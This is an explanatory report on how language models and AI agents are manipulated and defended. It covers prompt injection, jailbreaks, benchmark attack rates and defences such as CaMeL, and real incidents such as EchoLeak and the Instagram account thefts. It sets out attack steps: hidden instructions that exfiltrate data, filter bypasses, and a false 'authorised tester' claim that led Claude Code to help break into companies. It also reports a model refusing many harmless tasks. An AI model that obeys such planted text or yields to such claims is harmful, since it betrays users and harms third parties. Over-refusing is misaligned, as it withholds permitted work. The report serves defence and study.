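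Monitoring seems to reduce copying, at least for a while. Anthropic has said that after it introduced new safeguards, early evidence pointed to a 90% to 99% fall in the data distillers collected, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Anonymous sources in the same article claimed that the Chinese companies had then turned to OpenAI. If so, some of the copying moved elsewhere. NIST warns that determined attackers with enough resources can get around monitoring. Monitoring also gives little protection to people in the training data, since an attacker may need only a few ordinary-looking queries to test whether one record was included.

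Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. To investigate distillation, Anthropic examined requests closely enough to recognise a Chinese police database project and working passwords for a Russian government database. Many of the people who wrote those requests didn't know they were using Claude. Anthropic can also require users to prove their identity when it detects signs of abuse. This makes fake accounts harder to run, but some legitimate customers have to hand over more personal data.

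## How are language models and AI agents manipulated, and what protects them?

Attackers can manipulate a language model with ordinary sentences. They don't need its gradients or training data, because the model receives its instructions in the same form as its other input. A manipulated chatbot that only writes text can do limited harm, but an agent may also be able to open files, send mail or spend money.

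### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

The company with the spam filter uses a language model as a mail assistant for its staff. When an employee asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant's software combines the company's standing instructions, the employee's request and the messages into one text. The model calculates the probability of each next token from everything before it, so every earlier token can affect the result, whoever wrote it. The software separates the parts with markers, but these are tokens too. Training makes the model likely to treat the employee's request differently from a sentence in a message, but the calculation doesn't guarantee that it will.

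David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains the problem in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A careless website might build a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types as a name, so a visitor who types part of a command can make the database run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The database then treats the text as a name, even if it looks like a command.

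A language model doesn't separate instructions from data, so a programmer can't make it treat certain words only as data. David C concludes that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection as completely as they can stop SQL injection.

### Jailbreaks, direct injection and indirect injection

A jailbreak is a user's input that makes a model produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a bomb. In direct prompt injection, a user tries to override the instructions of the company that runs the application, for example by getting a shop's chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions. In indirect prompt injection, which NIST also calls agent hijacking, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model reads them while doing a task for a user. The user is then a victim and may never see the instructions.

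Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little against indirect injection. A model can learn to refuse to explain how to build a bomb, whoever asks, but forwarding a file is a normal task for an assistant and is wrong only if the instruction came from a stranger. The model therefore has to infer who gave the instruction from text in which a stranger can pose as the user.

In a contest in March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models. Indirect injections, which put instructions in material the agent reads, such as a document, worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. Those models are now old, but the contest showed that the indirect route gave attackers a large advantage.

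### A hidden instruction in a mail assistant

A hypothetical example shows how text that an AI agent reads can lead it to act. Dana, an employee, has an AI email assistant that can read her messages, search her files and send emails.

1. Dana asks for a summary of her unread mail. The software fetches five messages and adds them to the model's input.
2. One message is a lunch menu from a caterer she doesn't know. It contains a line of white text on a white background, which Dana can't see but the model reads like any other. The line tells AI assistants to find the company's salary list and send it to an outside address.
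3. Without that line, the model would almost certainly start writing a summary. The line makes it more likely that the next tokens will be a request to search Dana's files.
4. If the model writes that request, the software recognises the format, runs the search and adds the salary list to the model's input.
5. The model writes a request to send the list to the outside address, and the software sends it. The model then writes the summary, and Dana sees nothing unusual.

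The model produces only text throughout. The software turns some of the text into actions, and the assistant's permissions decide which actions are possible.

| The assistant's permissions | Worst result of the hidden line |
|---|---|
| Read the messages and write a summary | Dana reads a false or useless summary. |
| The same, plus search her files | Salary figures appear in a summary that only Dana sees. |
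| The same, plus send mail to anyone | A stranger receives the salary list. |
| The same, plus delete mail | The assistant also deletes the sent message, so Dana is less likely to discover the theft. |

To steal the list, the attacker must be able to get text in front of the model, and the model must have access to the list and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft. Blocking outgoing mail may not be enough, because an assistant that can open web addresses can also put information into the address. Some other kinds of damage require fewer conditions. If the assistant can delete files, the attacker only has to get text in front of the model.

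OpenAI found a real weakness like this in the agent of its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to act as the attacker. This model could test a draft attack on a simulation of the agent, read the agent's reasoning, and revise the draft several times before choosing a final version. One of its attacks planted an email in a test user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead.

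Anthropic points out that browsing makes the problem worse because every page, advertisement and embedded document can carry hidden instructions, and because the agent can do many things in response, such as filling in forms and downloading files.

### Training a model to rank instructions by source

Developers can train a model to follow their instructions first and the user's second, and to treat instructions in a web page or email as information only. One method, SecAlign, uses training examples that pair a user's request with a document containing an injected instruction. For each example, training makes a response that follows the user's request more likely than one that follows the injection.

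*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) compared SecAlign and other defences on several benchmarks. One of these, AgentDojo, gives an agent everyday tasks involving email, banking, travel bookings and the chat program Slack, and plants injections in the material it reads. On this benchmark, SecAlign reduced the success rate of attacks on Meta's Llama 3.3-70B from 15.5% to 1.5%, but it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 59.8% to 48.1%.

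SecAlign was much less effective on AgentLAB, a benchmark with harder attacks. An automated attacker refines each injection beforehand and spreads it across several records that the agent reads during a long task. These attacks succeeded 82.1% of the time without a defence and 45.6% with SecAlign.

Newer commercial models resist simple injections much better than older ones. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) adapted the AgentDojo benchmark for teams of agents and ran 949 attacks against each of five models. Without extra defences, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The paper warns that GPT-5.5's perfect score may only mean the benchmark's attacks were too weak.

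Fable 5's low rate may also reflect excessive caution. It refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in the same environment, even with no injection. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the well-known benchmark with attacks, so it might refuse less often in real use. Still, an agent that declines to start a task can't do much damage, so a low attack rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much useful work the agent does.

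A simpler method changes only the model's input. The software can mark untrusted text, which researchers call spotlighting, or repeat the user's request after that text. With Alibaba's Qwen3-max, spotlighting reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to 11.2% on the AgentDojo benchmark, but only from 76.3% to 74.4% on AgentLAB.

### Input and output classifiers

A classifier is a separate model that checks text before the main model reads it or before anyone sees the answer. Against jailbreaks, an input classifier checks for harmful requests and an output classifier checks for harmful answers. The output classifier may recognise a harmful answer even when the user has disguised the request. Against injections, an input classifier checks for instructions in text that should contain only information, and another classifier can review the agent's next action.

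Lists of forbidden phrases are a weak defence because, as David C notes, an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A good classifier can recognise new wording, but it may still confuse harmful instructions with useful ones. Li and colleagues describe a website that emails a one-time code and asks the user to enter it on a confirmation page. An agent logging in for the user has to follow that instruction, even though it did not come from the user.

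How well a defence works depends heavily on the attacks used to test it. PromptArmor, which uses an ordinary language model to remove suspicious content, cut the success rate of attacks against Qwen3-max on the AgentDojo benchmark from 21.2% to 0.8%. On another benchmark, AgentLAB, 60.3% of attacks still succeeded. Li and colleagues suspect that PromptArmor did so well on AgentDojo because its language model had seen that benchmark's standard attacks in training. Testers have defeated many published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection by adapting their attacks to each defence.

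Two checks can work better than one. Anthropic's "Auto Mode" scans incoming text for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in Anthropic's own browser test of 129 scenarios, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without these safeguards and never with them. If the scenarios were a random sample of real ones, 0 out of 129 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

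Layers of protection help most when they fail for different reasons. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 1% get past both. But attackers can design a prompt to beat each check in turn. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), summarising the International AI Safety Report, notes that layered protections have failed under such attacks.

### Limited permissions

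David C recommends treating a language model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its own. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks attackers will always be able to trick language models. A designer should therefore assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The caterer has no right to open the company's files or send mail from Dana's account, so an assistant reading the caterer's message shouldn't be able to either.

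Users can limit an agent's permissions too. OpenAI advises people to keep the Atlas agent logged out of their accounts when the task allows it, and to give it specific tasks. An agent told to do whatever the user's emails require is easier for an attacker to manipulate than one asked to summarise them.

Limiting which tools an agent may use isn't always enough. If Dana asks the assistant to pay a bill, it needs the payment tool, but a hidden instruction in another message could replace the account number. ToolFence, developed by Li and colleagues, therefore checks the details of each action. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, a language model turns the user's request into rules about which tools the agent may use, how often, and where values such as the recipient may come from. Ordinary software then checks every action against these rules. If the rules omit a legitimate step, a separate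 language model decides whether to allow it.

When the researchers removed the check on where values came from, the success rate of attacks on Llama 3.3-70B in another benchmark, ASB, rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. But the check inherently cannot catch a harmful value that comes from the right source. In one AgentDojo task, the user's own request gives the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord, so the check accepts it.

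The table shows results for Qwen3-max with several kinds of defence. The last column covers AgentDojo tasks with no attack. ToolFence's inventors ran all these tests, which is a reason to be cautious about its lead.

| Defence | Method | Attacks that succeeded, AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded, AgentLAB | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.2% | 76.3% | 66.3% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 11.2% | 74.4% | 70.1% |
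| PromptArmor | Removes suspicious text | 0.8% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| ToolFilter | Restricts the choice of tools | 1.5% | 40.4% | 48.3% |
| CaMeL | Plans without reading untrusted text | 0.0% | 35.2% | 43.1% |
| ToolFence | Checks each action and its details | 0.0% | 29.4% | 64.3% |

Methods that restrict what the agent can do stopped more attacks on AgentLAB than methods that only change or filter what it reads. But more than a quarter of attacks still succeeded against even the best method, so the zero success rates on AgentDojo don't show that the problem is solved.

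### Human confirmation

An agent can also ask the user before it does anything serious. OpenAI designs its agents to ask before completing a purchase or sending an email, and tells users to check the details. In Dana's case, a request to approve sending the salary list to an unknown address would probably expose the attack, but a vague request to continue with her mail wouldn't.

People who see many permission requests stop reading them carefully. Li and colleagues call this approval fatigue and report that users accept the vast majority of them. Dana may approve a harmful step out of habit if the agent asks before every small one. Asking only rarely requires the agent's developer to know in advance which actions are dangerous.

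Attackers can also try to hijack an agent without the user noticing, as participants did in a public contest that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied. According to Dziemian's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (2026), 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and none withstood every attack. A model that has already followed a hidden instruction might describe the action misleadingly, so a confirmation request is safer if ordinary software writes it from the actual recipient and file name.

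### CaMeL and separation by design

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti's team at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, doesn't rely on a model to recognise hidden instructions. It keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to use two language models, and adds methods from traditional computer security. With CaMeL, the assistant would handle Dana's request as follows:

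1. A planning model sees Dana's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but none of her mail. It writes a short program that fetches the unread messages, has them summarised and displays the summary.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and stores them without showing them to the planning model.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and writes the summary.
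4. The interpreter displays the summary.

The caterer's hidden line can still spoil the summary. But the program has no step that searches files or sends mail, and the planning model never reads anything that could make it add such a step.

This separation isn't enough when the user's request itself includes a risky action. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to send the salary list to the company's accountant, whose address is in one of today's messages. A line hidden in a message could make the quarantined model return a stranger's address, and the program would send the list there. To prevent this, CaMeL tags every value with its source and who may see it, and the interpreter checks a policy before using a tool. The policy could forbid sending a private file to an address from an unverified message.

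CaMeL stopped every AgentDojo attack on all four models that Li and colleagues tested, but it also made the agents slower and less capable. With Qwen3-max, the agent completed 43.1% of ordinary tasks instead of 66.3%. A subset of tasks took about 13 times as long as without a defence, compared with 1.6 times for ToolFence. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write the whole program before anyone knows what the data look like. A person booking travel would look at the available flights before deciding what to do, but CaMeL's planner has to provide for the possibilities in advance.

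More capable models lose less performance when they use CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested teams of agents on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. CaMeL may therefore become more practical as models get better at planning, though five models are weak evidence of a trend.

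CaMeL's guarantee also depends on which information its designer trusts. The planning model reads the descriptions of its tools, so an attacker who can change a description can influence the planner directly. This probably explains why 12.3% of attacks got past CaMeL on MCPTox, a benchmark that puts the attacker's instructions in tool descriptions. Untrusted data can also affect which of the program's existing steps the agent takes, though it can't add new ones.

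Protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applicants over Slack. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained a hidden instruction. A coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the entire request as coming from its user, so its planner read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

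The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next. They proved that, under mild assumptions, it can happen in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if one has a tool that returns untrusted data. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, makes agents send instructions and data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. In their version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the extra protection lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points.

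### Why attack rates need a number of attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt at an attack independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A company that reports only the 1% makes its model look much safer than it is against a persistent attacker.

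Real attempts aren't independent, so the success rate for one attempt isn't enough to calculate the rate for 100. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an older Anthropic model. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two rates would be 38% and 99%.

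The measured rates are lower partly because some situations are harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks never succeed on half of all tasks and succeed 2% of the time on the rest. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on each task, the attacker has succeeded on only about 43% of them.

Attackers who learn from their failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. The network equipment maker Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with conversations, in which the attacker could rephrase a refused request or approach it gradually. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, the success rate against GPT-5.4 was 2.7% for single prompts and 24.7% for conversations. For Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 3.6% to 16.2%. Although the article's title refers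 to prompt injection, many of the attacks were jailbreaks as defined here, such as using role play to obtain hate speech. Three small Amazon models were more vulnerable to single prompts than to conversations, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

Someone who attacks mail assistants can also target many people. If an injection works 0.2% of the time and the attacker sends it to a million people who use the same assistant, about 2,000 of those assistants will follow it. But failed attempts can give an attacker away. David C advises companies to record what their models read and do, and to investigate failed tool calls, because attackers probably need several tries to refine an injection.

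### Attack rates in late 2026

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public collection of 17 safety benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injection succeeded least often against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 2.3% within 15 attempts. Anthropic's models were close behind. Open-weight models generally did much worse, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

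The table's other figures come from a comparison that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in mid-2026, also using a Gray Swan benchmark. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes the benchmark as 1,130 different attacks in 28 scenarios, including writing code and operating a computer. Single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time.

| Test of indirect prompt injection | Model | Attackers' success within 15 attempts |
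|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan tracker, December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% |
| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% |
| | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% |
| Anthropic's comparison, mid-2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

The best models have clearly improved. A third of attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 within ten attempts, while one in 50 succeeded against Opus 5 within 15. The tests may not have been equally hard, but such a large difference is unlikely to come from the tests alone. Because tests may differ in difficulty, Opus 5's 2.0% doesn't show that it is safer than Gemini 4 Argon. Rankings can change even between tests of the same kind of attack. In Anthropic's browser test without extra safeguards, Sonnet 5 did better than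 Opus 5, with 0.93% against 3.7%.

Developers' own documents are hard to compare because each company chooses its own tests. VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported results for Opus 4.8 from an outside benchmark and its own browser test, while OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with an internal evaluation. Gray Swan runs the same tests on different companies' models and publishes the results in its tracker. It also sells private testing to AI companies, but says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes.

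In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four models for "universal" jailbreaks, which it defined as methods that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as biological weapons or hacking. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that each model faced 1,500 attacks assembled from publicly documented techniques. The tests found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

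Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The searches failed for the other two, which puts their cost above $14,200. FAR.AI calls its test a minimum standard because a skilled attacker could invent new techniques. Weaker safeguards at one company also limit what another company's safeguards can prevent, since someone whom Claude refuses can ask Grok.

### Can developers solve the problem or only manage it?

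OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It compares the problem to scams, which people reduce but never eliminate. It tries to find new attacks before criminals do, trains its models to resist them and improves the surrounding safeguards. OpenAI has an advantage in finding attacks because it can see its models' full reasoning and use a great deal of computing power. But each round of training protects mainly against attacks that somebody has already found.

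David C also thinks that companies can only reduce the likelihood and effects of prompt injection, and warns buyers to distrust any product that promises to stop it. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the job. The history of SQL injection shows what could happen if companies deploy language models without protection. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites already used databases without protection, and it took a decade of break-ins and leaks before safer defaults became normal.

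Supporters of security by design reply that a system can be safe even if its model is easy to fool. In the first CaMeL example, Dana's files stay private even if the quarantined model doesn't recognise the hidden line, because the program has no step that opens them and no wording of the attack can add one. Training and classifiers can't offer this assurance, because they only make each attempt less likely to succeed, and the attacker can keep trying.

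The two positions are closer than they sound, because OpenAI and the NCSC doubt that anyone can make the *model* immune, while CaMeL restricts the *system* around it. David C recommends such restrictions and cites CaMeL as one of the first major publications on them. OpenAI has moved in the same direction. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's March 2026 guidance advises developers to design systems so that a successful manipulation does limited damage.

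The remaining disagreement is about how much usefulness to give up, which depends on the task. An assistant that summarises mail can plan its actions before it reads anything, so separation sacrifices little usefulness and rules out the worst outcomes. A browser agent often has to read a page before it can know what to click next, and sometimes has to follow the page's instructions, so strict separation would prevent much of the work people want it to do. Developers can still limit its permissions, check its actions and ask for confirmation, but some risk will remain. For such an agent, OpenAI's and David C's view fits the evidence better, and it is a good reason not to give the agent access to a bank account or confidential files unless the task requires it.

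## What is known about attacks on systems in real use?

Benchmark scores estimate how often attempted attacks would succeed, but not how often people attempt them. Much less evidence exists about real attacks than about possible ones, and researchers rather than criminals carried out many of the attacks that papers call "real-world".

### Three grades of evidence

A laboratory demonstration shows that an attack works on a model under conditions the researchers chose. Radanliev, Santos and Maple (2026), in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, ran two standard attacks on public image collections and reviewed 78 studies. They warn that small changes to an X-ray could make a diagnostic system overlook a tumour. This warning is a reasonable inference from experiments, but it doesn't describe an actual patient's case. Their review also excluded blog posts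 and non-scholarly reports, which are the only sources for many accounts of real incidents.

Researchers provide stronger evidence when they attack a product that customers are using, with all its filters switched on, because this shows that a criminal could have done the same. The strongest evidence is an attack that harmed someone who hadn't agreed to a test.

| Case | Attacker | Grade of evidence |
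|---|---|---|
| Stickers on road signs | Researchers | Laboratory demonstration |
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Researchers | Flaw in a live product |
| Pages that confused a phishing detector, 2022 | Criminals | Flaw in a live product, with no known victim |
| Tay, 2016 | Twitter users | Harm |
| Instagram account recovery, 2026 | Account thieves | Harm |
| Break-ins with Claude Code and Codex, 2026 | One intruder | Harm |

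The oldest well-known case of harm is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users soon got it to post racist and abusive messages, partly by asking it to repeat their words. Microsoft withdrew it within a day, apologised, and blamed a coordinated attack. Repeating words on request doesn't necessarily involve learning, so those posts alone don't show data poisoning, although people often cite Tay as an example of it.

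### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's mail and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one email from an outsider could make it leak confidential information. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how the attack got past each protection:

1. A classifier checked incoming text for instructions aimed at the AI. The researchers worded the email as a request to its human recipient, and the classifier missed it.
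2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal documents. Following the email's instructions, it put confidential details into a web address in its answer. A filter removed ordinary links from answers but overlooked a less common way of writing them.
3. The employee would still have had to click the link. The researchers therefore made Copilot present the address as an image, which the employee's software tries to load automatically.
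4. The software blocked images from unapproved sites. However, the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, so the researchers sent the data through that.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Security published the details, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

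The researchers are the only people known to have used EchoLeak in an attack, although Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier way to steal data through Copilot, which became known in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot find private messages and hide their contents in a link. Unlike EchoLeak, this attack required the victim to click the link.

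Security specialists rate the severity of flaws from 0 to 10. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft gave the EchoLeak flaw 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. These scores reflect how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much damage could follow, so a flaw can be rated critical even if it has never harmed anyone.

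The absence of known victims is only weak evidence that there were none. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers and sent the stolen data from there, so the victim's browser and security software might have recorded nothing. A company could lose mail this way without knowing it had anything to report.

Researchers found more flaws of this kind in 2026. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes how Check Point used a shared internal service to pass instructions and stolen mail between two ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI has since closed that route. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Salt Labs got the agent Manus to run code hidden in an email. Manus warned its owner only after running the code. The company behind Manus later fixed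 the flaw.

Asking the user for confirmation doesn't always protect against attacks. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) reports an attack on several browser agents, including Claude in Chrome. The researchers planted a product review that copied the internal label of a real button, so an agent that meant to click "Read More" clicked "Buy Now". Claude in Chrome asks before it clicks, but its request didn't identify the button.

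### The Instagram account thefts

In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support assistant for all Facebook and Instagram accounts, which could help with password resets. Within weeks, thieves were using it to steal accounts, although Meta had presented it as a protection against account theft.

The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* describes how thieves took over the accounts. They made their connection appear to come from the victim's region, started a password reset, and asked the assistant to change the account's email address to their own. The assistant sent a confirmation code to that address, and then a password reset link. Some thieves reportedly passed an identity check with AI-generated videos based on the victim's public photos.

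The attackers' targets included the accounts of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora. They also took short usernames, which collectors buy, and sold them on Telegram. Two of these were reportedly worth more than $1 million combined.

Meta reported 20,225 affected people, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices*. SecurityWeek explains that Meta counted accounts that had a password reset through the tool, lacked two-factor authentication and showed signs of access by a thief. The real number could be lower, because some of the people who got in may have been the rightful owners. It could also be higher if, as The Decoder reported, the thieves could bypass two-factor authentication, because Meta's count would then leave out some victims.

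Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska gives 31 May as the day the company discovered the flaw, but The Decoder reports an emergency fix on 29 May. The thefts had gone on for nearly seven weeks. Meta disabled the chatbot, cancelled the reset links and made affected users choose new passwords.

It is unclear whether anyone manipulated the language model. The Decoder calls the thefts prompt injection, but *Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts* (Devitt, 2026) reports that Meta's lawyer blamed a bug and wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended." If the assistant was free to send codes to any address a user gave, the thieves could get one by asking, without overriding its instructions. In that case, the main failure was an ordinary missing check in the software behind the assistant. Sending the code to the address already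 on file would have stopped this method, whatever the thief told the assistant.

### Break-ins by a supposed security tester

An attacker can also manipulate a model to harm someone who doesn't use it. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* summarises a June 2026 report by the malware researchers OALABS about an intruder with almost no hacking skill who used two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

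Claude objected to requests nine times and Codex once. The intruder got around these objections by claiming to be running an authorised security test, a simple jailbreak. Claude then searched a list of targets for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, copied files and wrote a report on each victim. It also ranked the victims by how much ransom they might pay. The intruder broke into at least 14 companies but apparently made no money. One machine was connected to a wallet with about $4 million in bitcoin, but the file with the wallet's keys was encrypted.

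The evidence is unusually good because the intruder had installed the agents on someone else's server, where an acquaintance of OALABS found more than 1,000 recorded sessions, with prompts, commands and the models' reasoning. By contrast, the evidence for the best-known case of this type comes mainly from the developer, Anthropic. In November 2025, it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. That group had also posed as security testers.

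This kind of jailbreak is hard to prevent because real testers also claim to have permission, and the wording alone doesn't show who does. A provider could check a tester's identity and contract before allowing such work, but this would delay honest customers.

Many other criminals now use AI agents without needing to trick them. *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* reports 1,269 attack projects against more than 100 companies, with a success rate of about 10%. These are ordinary break-ins that use AI as a new tool, not attacks on AI systems, unless the attackers had to get around a model's restrictions.

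### Why the 2026 test incidents are a separate matter

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own models had got into outside companies' systems. Anthropic's cases happened while it was testing its models' hacking skills. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet.

These incidents affected real organisations, but no attacker had manipulated the models. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between safety, which protects people from an AI system, and security, which protects the system from malicious outsiders. It treats the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as caused by AI and leaves them out of its work on security reports. The same events would have counted as adversarial machine learning if, for instance, someone had planted instructions that made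 the models target those companies.

Investigators of an attack need to know who the attacker was, what they could see and change, and which weakness they exploited. If the incident was a test that went wrong, investigators need to know why the model went beyond its task and why the test environment didn't contain it.

### What practitioners have reported

Surveys can reveal attacks that never reach the news. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems. Only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic" and worried far more about phishing and malware.

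Ten organisations named poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most, and only two named adversarial examples, despite the large amount of research on them. The organisations were reporting their fears rather than attacks they had experienced, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that Tay's fame influenced the answers.

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) report that 24 of 139 practitioners (17.3%) said they had seen someone circumvent an AI system. When asked for details, only five of the 24 described an attack on machine learning. Six described data breaches, four described other security problems such as botnets, and nine gave too little information to classify.

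Even some of those five cases are doubtful. Two of the three evasion cases were recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The third involved job seekers who spammed a recruitment system. Of the two poisoning cases, one was vague. In the other, workers who labelled training data delayed or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them. None of the five replies mentioned a calculated perturbation.

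The team recruited the 139 people through personal contacts and online communities, so they weren't a random sample. Even in a random sample of that size, five cases would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 1% to 8%. The survey does show that asking about "circumvention" will produce a figure several times too high unless someone reads the descriptions.

*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) also reports semi-automated fraud against machine-learning systems, based on interviews with 15 practitioners at European start-ups. All three studies came out before ChatGPT, so they have little bearing on prompt injection. In 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues asked 23 experts what an incident report should contain, not how many attacks they had seen.

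### Do real attackers compute gradients?

At a 2022 research seminar, people from industry repeatedly told academics that "real attackers guess". In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) followed up by searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

They then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector to find phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, so human experts had to check them. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a smaller set, the team found cropping, blurring and similar decades-old tricks, which NIST's report also mentions.

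Real systems also allow an attacker fewer queries than a laboratory model does, and the attacker learns less from each response. Facebook's spam detection has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large numbers of similar requests, so they would stop an attacker who needs thousands of queries. Deep learning matters most in the last layer, which few events reach. The response is also delayed and depends on several layers, so a spammer can't easily tell which part of the system made the decision.

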